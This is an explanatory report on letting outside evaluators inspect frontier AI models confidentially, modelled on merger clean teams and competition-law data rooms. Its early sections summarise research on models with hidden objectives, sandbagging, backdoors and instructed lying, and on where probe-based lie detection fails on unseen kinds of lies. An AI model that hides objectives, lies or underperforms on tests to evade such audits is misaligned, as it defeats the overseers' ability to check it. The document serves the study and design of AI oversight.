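# Confidential evaluation of frontier AI models on the pattern of clean teams and regulatory data rooms

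## What outside evaluators need to see and why developers keep it secret

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies, called developers, train them. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and check whether the safeguards work as advertised.

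Most evaluators have the same access as a paying customer, who can send the model prompts and read its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the model's inner workings or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained it. Developers treat this information as trade secrets and decide case by case who may see it.

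Confidential evaluation means letting selected outsiders examine a developer's secrets without spreading them. Other fields have long used similar arrangements. Merging companies appoint clean teams, isolated groups that may read a rival's sensitive figures but pass on only vetted summaries. Authorities and courts use data rooms, controlled physical or virtual spaces where named people can examine confidential material but not take it away. Whether such arrangements suit AI models depends on what evaluators need to see and what a developer would lose if it got out.

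### Weights, activations, data and records

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them and knows how to run them has the model. They are also the most useful thing for an evaluator to have, since someone who controls the weights can remove safety training, retrain the model on new material and record everything that happens inside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this kind of tampering brought out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed.

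Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An evaluator with several checkpoints can trace when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that accompany false statements. Probes may also help detect sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could.

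Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn. An evaluator who knows roughly how much hazardous biology the developer's filters missed, and in which languages, knows what to test for.

Evaluators also need the developer's internal records: its own test results, incident reports, minutes, decision logs and accounts of how it used its computers. These records can show whether the developer published only its favourable results, followed its own rules before the release, or trained another model without telling anyone, none of which testing can establish. Full test transcripts also help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that nobody tested properly. In practice, evaluators have received much less. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, a bare statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

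### Levels of access

Access to a model is usually described as black-box (outputs only), grey-box (outputs and some internal signals) or white-box (full access to the internals). Charnock and colleagues turned these categories into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and added what the developer tells the evaluator and how much time the evaluator has.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) adds | AL3 (white-box) adds |
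|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, to checkpoints and to versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; retraining towards a goal of the evaluator's choice; the filters themselves |
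| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, subjects of safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of contents; how the developer selected and cleaned the data |
| Internal tests | Assertions about the results | Description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

(Gradients are the numbers that show how a small change in each part of the model would change its output.)

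The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word, and the levels are meant to fill that gap. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1. They would use AL2 for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, and of no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. The 20 days were also an aspiration, since the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had about a week.

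A developer that promises "AL3" could mean either a well-equipped interface or access to the weights and full training data, because the label has been defined in two ways. AL3 as Charnock and colleagues list it contains no copy of the weights. A developer can serve activations and gradients through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Brundage and colleagues count the weights themselves as part of white-box access. So does *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, which borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 but puts both the weights and the full training data in the top level.

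Brundage and colleagues also name a category separate from the ladder, "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs and the organisation's internal records, along with custom retraining and versions of the model that do not refuse. The separation is useful because a developer can grant one kind of access without the other. An evaluator might be able to study every activation without knowing anything about the training data, or read board minutes but use the model only through a chat window.

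### Whether deeper access finds more

The most direct evidence comes from an auditing game, an exercise in which teams try to find out what is wrong with a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective. According to the summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both kinds of access, so the comparison does not show which of the two accounted for its success.

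Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access more finely. They simulated an auditor by training a probe to carry out an audit, then varied three resources and recorded how well the probe did. The first resource was access. The probe started with only the model's output, then got the raw score behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, added one at a time from the output back towards the input. The second, "data", was the number of queries to the model, and the third, "compute", was the size of the probe. They did not vary access to the weights or the training data.

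Their first audit concerned fairness. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had the probe estimate, for each one, the gap between its average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction and $A$ marks the group. More queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs and the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

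The second audit tested whether the probe could catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to detect, Goyal and colleagues chose the closest input on which the model reached the opposite answer with similar confidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this audit and scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

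With access only to the model's prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model. Internal access therefore matters most here, and nothing else makes up for its absence. Even with full access, the probe averaged only about 0.7, which is far from reliable detection, though that average includes the smallest probes and those with the least data.

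The third audit used real language models, four of them with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers give their sizes in billions of weights). The probe classified replies as lies or not. In the training examples, a reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

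Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internals scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

If one layer of activations provides most of the benefit of full access, a developer might be able to satisfy an evaluator by supplying only that layer, and so keep more of its secrets. Two of the paper's other findings make this option somewhat less promising. First, the value of access varied widely between models. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral, which kept gaining from deeper layers, but only 0.08 on Gemma, and nobody could have known how much it would add without first having full access to the model. Second, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained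 on. With full access and the maximum data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where the model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, they did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral, and more access sometimes made them worse.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, queries and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, which gives developers and evaluators room to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that an evaluator limited to prompting would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even with the whole training set to read. Both positions can hold if the scope for substitution depends on what is being tested. More outputs will settle a question about fairness, which is a property of outputs, but deliberate concealment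 is meant to make outputs uninformative, so the evaluator needs access to more than outputs to detect it. However, the experiments behind this are small. Two of the three used toy classifiers with five inputs, and the case for access to weights and training data still rests largely on the auditing game.

Goyal and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals also helps protect evaluators against manipulation by the developer. A developer can easily flip a single output, but would have to work much harder to fake many layers of activations that lead convincingly to that output. But an evaluator who receives activations through the developer's interface still depends to some degree on the developer's honesty.

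### What developers fear

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that showed its training methods to outsiders without conditions would risk a leak and would also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them. Some formal arrangement is therefore in the developer's interest even when it trusts the evaluator completely.

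In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, developers accept that outside assessment can confirm internal work, test it by other methods and supply missing expertise. They insist that it complements internal safety processes rather than replacing them. They want assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and weights, and to prove that they can handle secrets before receiving any. Requiring that proof is reasonable, but limiting information to the minimum means someone has to decide what the minimum is. The developer knows what material exists and has reasons to keep the list short, while the evaluator often cannot tell what would have been useful without having seen it. The spread between Mistral and Gemma is a small example.

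Developers and evaluators tend to use "security" or "confidentiality" as a single label for at least four separate fears, which call for different remedies.

**Theft of the weights.** Model theft comes first in a list of seven security risks that Hurel and colleagues drew up with the help of 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. They rate each form of access by how much an attack relies on it, and "high" means that the access is a main route to the harm. For theft, they rate the ability to read a model's internals as high. They rate plain querying as medium, because a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. The closest they come to a precedent is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent and could not be recalled.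 Of the developers' fears, however, theft is the most open to technical remedies, since the weights can stay on a machine that the evaluator uses but cannot copy from.

**Know-how reaching rivals.** Know-how is secret knowledge that a person can carry away in memory, such as a training method or the proportions of a data mixture. Hurel and colleagues call the danger "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about the process to build a similar model without stealing the original. They rate access to training data as a high risk for reconstruction and querying as a low one, nearly the reverse of the risks for model theft. Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres. He was not an evaluator, but Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers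 could pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. A locked room can't prevent this, so the remedies have to limit what each person learns and where they may work next.

**Exposure of personal or licensed training data.** A developer may keep training data secret to protect other people's interests as well as its own. Training sets can contain private information, and Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts who may see some of these sets. A publisher's licence may also restrict who can see its texts. In such cases the developer cannot give evaluators access by its own consent alone. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk wherever evaluators handle training data. Refusing evaluators does not remove the risk, because researchers have extracted training text from models through ordinary queries.

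**Leakage of the evaluator's tests to the developer.** The fourth fear is the evaluator's. Its test questions are useful only while the developer has not trained on them, because after that a high score may show only that the questions were in the training data. When evaluators run their tests through a developer's interface, the developer can record every one. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on this material, and want test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests and the evaluator from taking anything out. Most older confidentiality arrangements protect only the party that owns the documents, so rules borrowed from them are hard to apply to this fear.

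It is unclear how likely these risks are. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations. The closest example is LLaMA, but Meta had given the model itself to a large group of researchers without effective restrictions, which no one proposes for a frontier model today. Developers' fears are reasonable, but the record so far supports granting access under careful conditions more than it supports refusing it.

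### Five questions for any arrangement

Conditions have different names and paperwork in different fields. Five questions show what they have in common and allow a merger, a drug file and a set of model weights to be compared.

1. **Who gets in?** The answer covers expertise, vetting and conflicts of interest. It also covers what people may do afterwards, since a cooling-off period, a time during which they may not take certain jobs or assignments, is one of the few defences against know-how walking out of the door.
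2. **What can they see and run?** Reading a developer's test results is different from repeating the tests, and repeating them is different from designing new ones. The access levels describe the model side of this, and outside-the-box access the rest.
3. **Where does the work happen?** An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Another possibility is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The choice of place decides which side can watch the other.
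4. **What may leave?** Someone usually checks notes, results and reports before they go out, and may remove confidential passages before publication. Whoever holds that power can use it to protect a secret or to bury a finding, so it matters whether a neutral person reviews the cuts.
5. **Who settles disputes and punishes breaches?** Hurel and colleagues assign each of their security controls either to the developer or to developer and evaluator jointly, and none to an outside referee. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation that works fast enough not to hold up the audit, and real penalties for evaluators who misuse what they see. Where a developer refuses access without good reason, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

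## Clean teams in company mergers

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs facts that competitors should not know about each other, such as what the target charges and what it plans to sell next year. The two companies are rivals until the deal closes and ownership changes hands. If the deal falls through, they stay rivals, and the buyer knows the target's prices. Companies set up clean teams so that a buyer can value a target without showing those facts to the buyer's employees who compete with the target.

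### What the law forbids before closing

Months can pass between signing and closing, partly because competition authorities have to review large mergers. Lawyers call it gun-jumping when the companies start to act as one before closing.

The EU's Merger Regulation, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c. Commission européenne* (2023), imposes two separate duties on companies planning a large merger. They must notify the European Commission before carrying it out, and they must not carry it out until the Commission clears it. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to 10% of turnover. A buyer can breach the second by gaining decisive influence over the target before clearance, even if it owns no shares. According to Cooley's *European Commission Gets Tough on Gun Jumping* (2018), a buyer can gain that influence through a right to veto the target's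 strategic decisions, or by obtaining the target's sensitive information and using it to plan its own strategy.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large mergers and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. The Sherman Act separately bans agreements that restrain competition, and applies to merging companies until their merger closes.

In 2018 guidance, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that companies that know each other's prices and plans can coordinate without merging, so an exchange of information can do much the same harm as an anticompetitive merger. In one of their examples, the chief executives of two hair transplant companies repeatedly shared price floors, discounts and expansion plans with each other. The FTC did not oppose the companies' merger, but it brought a charge over the exchange.

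FTC staff recommend clean teams, but the merging companies set them up, choose their members and enforce their rules, usually through their lawyers. The FTC has no members on the team and doesn't use it to inspect the companies. It gets involved afterwards, if it finds that secrets went to the wrong people. Its guidance advises lawyers who discover an improper exchange to stop it and tell the FTC before its staff find the documents. A clean team is therefore a private arrangement whose members work for the buyer. It wasn't designed to let an outsider check whether a company is behaving well, which is what AI evaluators want to do.

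### A clean-team agreement step by step

In May 2026 the British testing company Intertek drew up clean team terms with EQT, an investment firm considering an offer for it. EQT needed a clean team because companies it controlled might compete with Intertek. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) has almost the same wording as Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026), which covers a possible offer by Tinicum and Blackstone for the British company Senior. The terms therefore appear to be close to a standard form.

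Each side first chooses its members, listing its own employees by name and role and its outside advisers by firm. Members must need the information for the deal. From the day they join, they may not take part in pricing, sales, marketing or research and development where the two sides compete, unless both sides agree in writing to an exception. The other side must consent to each new member. Intertek and EQT gave each other twelve hours to answer, after which silence counts as consent. Employees sign a personal statement, while a law firm or consultancy can confirm on behalf of all its staff.

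The owner of the information then marks what only the clean team may see, and must do so reasonably and in good faith. Intertek's examples include business plans, supply contracts, prices and margins. Tinicum's also include unannounced research programmes and their results, proprietary technologies and trade secrets, which are closer to what an AI developer would want to protect. The marked documents can go into virtual data room folders that only the team can open. FTC staff suggest preventing users from downloading or emailing the documents, and checking whether a bidder could infer a hidden fact by combining several of them.

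The buyer's managers still have to decide whether to buy, so the clean team needs a way to report its findings to them. A member who wants to pass on anything based on marked information first sends the draft to outside competition lawyers, who act for the side receiving the information. The lawyers cut details or combine figures until the text is no longer commercially sensitive. A report might give the target's average margin in a region but leave out the margin on a named customer. Any fact that editing can't make safe stays within the team.

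For twelve months after talks end without a deal, Intertek and EQT may not put a team member into a commercial role in the areas where they compete. For a member who leaves the team early, the twelve months start on the last day of access. The *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024) between Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment company, and three bidders instead bars members from such roles for as long as the information could be misused, and for at least six months. If a deal closes, the buyer owns the secrets and can drop the restrictions.

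Members also have to return or destroy what they received within ten working days after the deal fails, they leave or the owner makes a reasonable request. Intertek and EQT made exceptions for automatic backups and for records that the law or existing retention policies require them to keep. Hargreaves Lansdown's terms also cover analyses based on the secrets, and FTC staff recommend the same for bidders' internal work. The cooling-off period has to deal with what members remember, since returning or destroying documents doesn't affect it.

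Disputes under all three agreements go to the English courts. The bidders for Hargreaves Lansdown accepted responsibility for breaches by their advisers and agreed that the company could seek both damages and a court order to stop a breach.

### Altice and PT Portugal

The European Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018) describes a merger in which the buyer had neither a confidentiality agreement nor a clean team for its due diligence, the examination of the target before signing. Altice, a cable and telecoms group based in the Netherlands, agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal for €7.4 billion. It already owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and ONI, and the Commission later cleared the deal on condition that Altice sell both.

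Senior managers from Altice and PT Portugal met three times after the deal was signed but before the Commission cleared it. Altice's managers obtained PT Portugal's recent revenues and margins, its network costs by type of area, and its month-by-month plans for retaining business customers. From 11 March 2015 PT Portugal also sent weekly performance figures, which Altice asked it to break down further by product. PT Portugal asked Altice for advice on pricing its packages of phone, internet and television.

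Some people on both sides were uneasy. PT Portugal's finance chief warned against large, detailed meetings while approval was pending, and an Altice executive told a colleague that he was "not comfortable with this type of emails".

Altice argued that clean teams are hard to use in practice because averaged and anonymous figures are of limited help in valuing a company and understanding how it works, so managers eventually need detail. It also claimed that its ten top executives had effectively served as a clean team, since none of them managed Cabovisão or ONI.

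The first argument is reasonable, but it did not fit the facts. Due diligence had ended in November, and the Commission found that valuing the business could not justify exchanges months later. It rejected the second argument because the executives ran Altice's operations and had signed no agreement to protect the information. It also held that it did not need to prove Altice had used what it learned, because once a competitor has such information, the harm is done and is difficult to reverse.

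The Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify the merger before starting to carry it out, and another €62.25 million for acting before clearance. In 2021 the EU's General Court cut the notification fine to €56.025 million. The Court of Justice upheld both penalties in 2023 but cut the notification fine by another €3.1 million, according to White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A*. The two fines then totaled about €115 million.

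In fining Altice, the Commission relied mainly on the veto rights in the purchase contract and on seven occasions when Altice had influenced PT Portugal's decisions, rather than on the lack of a clean team. The exchanges of information contributed to the finding of early control. The General Court accepted this but did not discuss the missing clean team, as The National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules* points out. The case also shows that an authority may see little of such exchanges as they happen, since the Commission learned of a meeting between the companies' managers from the press.

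### Omnicare v. UnitedHealth

Merging companies can lawfully share sensitive information if they are careful about who receives it and in what form. The main US example is *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*, a 2011 decision by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. The health insurers UnitedHealth and PacifiCare began merger talks in 2005, while each was preparing to offer prescription drug plans under a new government programme. Both were also negotiating prices with Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied nursing homes.

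Before buying PacifiCare, UnitedHealth wanted to know how risky its drug plans were. An actuary from a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's representatives, who told him the average bids they expected to make. In return, he gave them UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope addressed to a PacifiCare executive who was not in the room. He then wrote a summary of the risks and did no further work on the drug programme. UnitedHealth's board approved the purchase after a briefing on his summary.

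UnitedHealth had agreed to pay Omnicare the average wholesale price of each drug less 12%, plus a fee. PacifiCare later got a better deal, and soon after the merger UnitedHealth abandoned its own contract and joined PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired to push its prices down.

The court ruled for the insurers. They had shared "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges*, after outside lawyers redacted sensitive material, according to Manatt's *Cautious Due Diligence Defeats Allegations of Conspiracy and Gun Jumping*. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pretransaction Information Exchange* (2011) reports that the judges were concerned that strict limits could discourage companies from examining each other properly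 before a merger, and that without any limits, rivals could use merger talks as cover for fixing prices.

Much like a clean team, the actuary saw the figures, passed on a summary and stayed out of work where he could have used them. But the safeguards had gaps. In answer to written questions, PacifiCare had told UnitedHealth that it expected to pay pharmacies the wholesale price less 16%. The insurers' care helped them, but the outcome also differed from that in Altice because the legal tests were different. Omnicare had to show a conspiracy, while the Commission did not have to show any effect on the market.

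### The EP Energy penalty

The largest US penalty for gun-jumping came in January 2025. Verdun Oil, which shared management with another producer, XCL Resources, had agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. The FTC alleged that EP let the two companies take over much of its daily business almost at once, as Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal* reported. During the waiting period, the companies halted production, coordinated management decisions and exchanged sensitive information, according to Akerman's *FTC Imposes Record "Gun Jumping" Penalty For Illegal Pre-Merger Conduct* (2025).

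The three companies settled for $5.68 million, with XCL and Verdun responsible for half and EP for the other half (Gibson Dunn, 2025). A target that opens its business to a buyer too early can therefore be liable along with the buyer. As in Altice, the case was mostly about control and only partly about information. The record penalty was about 0.4% of the purchase price, compared with the roughly 1.6% that Altice ultimately paid.

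### Whether AI evaluators could work as a clean team

Clean teams are most relevant to developers' fear that someone will learn their know-how and take it to a rival. The same fear comes up in litigation. The FTC (2024) opposed giving two companies' in-house lawyers access to competitors' confidential material because the lawyers had a role in competitive decisions. The fear also arises when a company must develop a product without drawing on someone else's protected information. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Use of Clean Rooms* covers screening employees for earlier exposure to such information and putting those who have had it on a separate "dirty team".

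These remedies control where people work, so they do little to prevent theft of the weights, which nobody could memorise. They also assume that there are enough qualified people. A large buyer has accountants, and can hire consultants, who understand a price list but never set prices. Far fewer people can read a training method and judge what it means for safety, and many of them do research for a developer. Intertek's terms would exclude anyone doing research in a competing part of the business. That leaves independent evaluators, and a cooling-off period would make each of them unavailable for months at a time.

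Suppose five developers each have places for six evaluators, an assignment lasts four months, and evaluators may do no other evaluation work for the following twelve months. Each person can then evaluate for only four months out of every sixteen. Keeping the 30 places filled takes 120 people, 90 of whom are barred from evaluation work at any given time.

The number falls if evaluators may return to the same developer, whose secrets they already know, and serve the twelve months only when they move to a different one. For $P$ places, assignments of $a$ months and a bar of $c$ months, the number of people needed is

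$$N = P\left(1 + s\,\frac{c}{a}\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of assignments after which the evaluator moves to another developer.

| Rule | People needed for 30 places |
|---|---|
| Four-month assignments, twelve-month bar after every one | 120 |
| The same, with a six-month bar | 75 |
| Twelve-month assignments, twelve-month bar after every one | 60 |
| Four-month assignments, twelve-month bar only on changing developer, one in three changes | 60 |
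| The same, but nobody changes developer | 30 |

Thirty is the minimum before allowing for holidays or resignations. Restricting evaluators to one developer also lowers the quality of their work, because they cannot compare its practices with those of others and may come to depend on its goodwill for their jobs.

Another way to reduce the number of evaluators needed is to restrict only those who learn something useful to another developer. Intertek and EQT allowed for several clean teams, with different members handling different kinds of information. If two of the six evaluators at each developer studied training methods and the other four only tested the model, the twelve-month bar could apply to just ten of the 30 places. Those ten would need 40 people and the other places 20, so 60 would be enough even if everyone changed developer each time. Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings for training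 data and querying support this division.

It is unclear how long the bar should last. A twelve-month rule is based on the assumption that a price list will have lost most of its value by then. Some training methods may be obsolete sooner, while others could stay useful for years. Hargreaves Lansdown's rule, which ties the bar to how long the information could be misused, makes more sense for know-how, but someone would have to decide when the information could no longer be misused.

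A bar on all other evaluation work would also be stricter than the merger agreements, which keep clean team members out of commercial roles at a competitor but let them do other work in the meantime. Hargreaves Lansdown's terms expressly allow outside advisers to advise on unrelated matters, provided they don't use the secrets. An independent evaluator resembles an outside adviser more than an employee of the buyer, so merger practice gives only limited support to developers that proposed in 2026 to restrict evaluators' work for rivals. Those developers could fairly reply that the comparison favours evaluators, because a lawyer can lose the right to practise for misusing a client's secrets and an evaluator usually holds no professional licence.

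Reporting findings would be harder in an AI evaluation than in a merger. Altice's complaint about averaged figures applies more strongly to AI evaluation, because lawyers cannot average a description of how a safeguard fails the way they average prices. Under Intertek's terms, the team could never share a finding that nobody could edit into a safe form, which in a safety evaluation could suppress the most important result.

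Copying the merger model would also put the evaluator's lawyers in charge of redactions, which would prevent the developer from suppressing a finding. Developers might well object, because merger law would give those lawyers no reason to be strict. In a merger, the receiving side risks a fine if it receives too much information. A contract or a new rule would have to give the evaluator's lawyers a similar incentive.

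A clean-team agreement does not give either side a right to see the other's information. Intertek and EQT agreed that, after discussion between their lawyers, either side could withhold any information for any reason. This works well enough in a merger because the seller usually wants the sale, and a buyer who learns too little can offer less or abandon the deal. But an evaluator who withdraws does not stop the developer from releasing the model, unless a law or contract makes the release depend on the evaluation.

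## Data rooms and confidentiality rings in competition cases

Neither side of a merger can force the other to open its files to a clean team, but a company has a legal right to see the European Commission's evidence before the Commission blocks its merger or fines it for a cartel. Much of that evidence is prices, costs and bids that the Commission collected from the company's rivals. Handing over this data would give the company the same kind of information that Altice got from PT Portugal.

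### The right to see the file

The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework*, which describes its procedures to an international network of competition agencies, traces the conflict between access to the file and confidentiality to EU law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone access to their own file but protects business secrets. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials to disclose such secrets, even after they leave office. Neither access nor confidentiality takes precedence automatically, and the Commission can disclose a confidential document if it needs the document to prove an infringement or if the document could help clear the company.

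The conflict becomes acute when the Commission issues its statement of objections, which sets out its case. The company then gets an electronic copy of the file without the Commission's internal documents or other companies' secrets. The owner of a strategy memo can often black out a few passages and leave the rest readable, but if the prices in a database are blacked out, there is nothing left to check.

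In such cases the European Commission can open a data room, which its *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* calls an "exceptional tool". The room lets the defence examine material that the Commission already holds, whereas AI evaluators want to examine material that only the developer holds.

### Inside the Commission's data room

Moldova's competition authority, Consiliul Concurenței, is adopting the same procedure. Its *Tabel de concordanță* (2026) compares the Moldovan draft with the Commission's best practices, standard rules and non-disclosure agreement.

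The Commission's competition department, DG Competition, decides whether to open a data room. When a company asks for one, the department writes to the data providers, the businesses whose secrets would be disclosed, and seeks their consent. The providers can comment on the rules and check the list of visitors for conflicts of interest. If a provider fears retaliation, for instance because it has given evidence against a large customer, DG Competition can disguise the data by changing the currency, removing the names of countries or combining some of the figures, provided the defence can still use the data.

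Only outside economists and lawyers may enter the data room. Their client must first release them from any professional duty to tell the client everything relevant they learn. Each visitor gives their name, identity document number, job and employer, and signs the non-disclosure agreement.

The room is at DG Competition's offices in Brussels and is open from nine to six for an agreed number of working days. Visitors must leave phones and laptops outside, and staff may search them as they enter and leave. The computers hold read-only copies of the data, statistical software and, where the defence needs it, the Commission's own code. Visitors may also bring their own code. They can therefore rerun the Commission's calculation, change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. The software logs every operation on the data, and the logs stay on the machine.

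Under the European Commission's *Best practices for the submission of economic evidence and data collection* (2011), an econometric study submitted to the Commission without its data and code is unlikely to carry much weight. The Commission must also be able to reproduce work done in the data room.

Advisers may take notes, copy data within the room and print on numbered sheets, but they can't take any of it away, even if it contains no secrets. They can tell their client what they found only through a report, which they must write while they still have access. DG Competition checks the report for business secrets, then sends it to the client.

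Advisers may also write a confidential version, which shows their calculations and goes to the Commission but not to the client. If they find that a predicted price rise depends on one rival's mistyped invoices, they can show the Commission the invoices and tell the client only that the prediction rests on faulty data. Clean teams have no equivalent, but an AI evaluator could likewise give a regulator the details of a broken safeguard and publish only that it failed.

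A company that wants more access, or a data provider that wants to prevent it, must first raise the matter with DG Competition. If that doesn't resolve it, either can go to the Hearing Officer, a Commission official independent of the investigating team, who can order disclosure in a data room. Moldova copied nearly all of the procedure but marked the two paragraphs on the Hearing Officer as inapplicable.

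If one adviser breaks a rule, everyone on that company's team has to leave at once. The Commission and the data providers can sue for damages, and the Commission can report the offender to a bar association or other professional body. Each adviser also promises to report any breach, including their own. However, none of the agreement's seven undertakings restricts whom an adviser may work for next. That is tolerable when the secret is a table of prices that nobody could memorise, but it would be a serious gap for training methods, which an adviser could remember.

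### Confidentiality rings and protective orders

A confidentiality ring gives a named group of people access to confidential documents, usually without requiring them to visit the authority's offices. In EU cases, the companies negotiate the terms, and a ring saves data providers much of the work of preparing redacted copies.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) planned a confidentiality ring for its 2018 investigation of investment consultants, the firms that advise pension funds on choosing asset managers. Under the CMA's *Draft confidentiality ring undertakings*, each company's outside advisers would collect a hard drive with data on products' performance, fees and discounts. They could make up to ten copies, on password-protected computers at their own premises. The ring was to open on 29 March and close on 19 April, a period of 14 working days excluding the Easter holidays.

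The advisers could give their client a summary only after the CMA had confirmed in writing that it contained none of the secret data. The summary also couldn't help the client work out its position relative to any particular competitor. By the closing date, the advisers had to return the drive and delete the copies, including backups, but they could keep one copy of their submission for a possible appeal.

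The CMA had weaker control over the data than the Commission because it couldn't watch the advisers at work. It relied more on penalties. It could exclude an offender from all its later rings and disclosure rooms (its name for data rooms) and report them to their professional body. Unlawful disclosure was also a criminal offence. At a 2016 CMA roundtable, participants generally preferred rings because they were quicker and cheaper, and thought rooms necessary only for extremely sensitive material. They also saw the threat of prosecution as a useful deterrent. A 2026 draft revision of the CMA's *Transparency and Disclosure* (2024) keeps the criminal offence and applies the restrictions to anyone who receives information from the CMA.

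An authority can also make a data room too restrictive to be of much use. In 2013, while investigating private hospitals, the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, admitted three outside advisers for each of three hospital groups, on only two days. The advisers could not take notes away, and officials redacted the notes they made. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's preliminary view was that it was substantively correct that the advisers could use only their own client's data (*1218 BMI Healthcare Limited Transcript Hearing 200913*, 2013).

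The tribunal upheld the use of data rooms in principle but found these conditions too strict, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Appeal Tribunal rules that use of data rooms is lawful* (2013). The advisers needed full notes, the means to test the authority's model and the chance to return to the data room.

Restrictions on advisers can also reduce the number willing to review confidential material. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *1218 BMI Transcript of hearing 300913* (2013) records that other lawyers at Shearman & Sterling had not signed the undertaking because they could not accept an "adviser disqualification". Cooling-off periods for AI evaluators could have the same effect.

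Courts sometimes use confidentiality rings with two levels. Chambers' *Commission publishes guidance on confidentiality in damages actions* describes an inner ring, usually of outside advisers, who see the most sensitive documents, and an outer ring that also includes in-house staff. An AI developer could adopt a similar division, allowing a few people to read about its training methods and a larger group to see test results.

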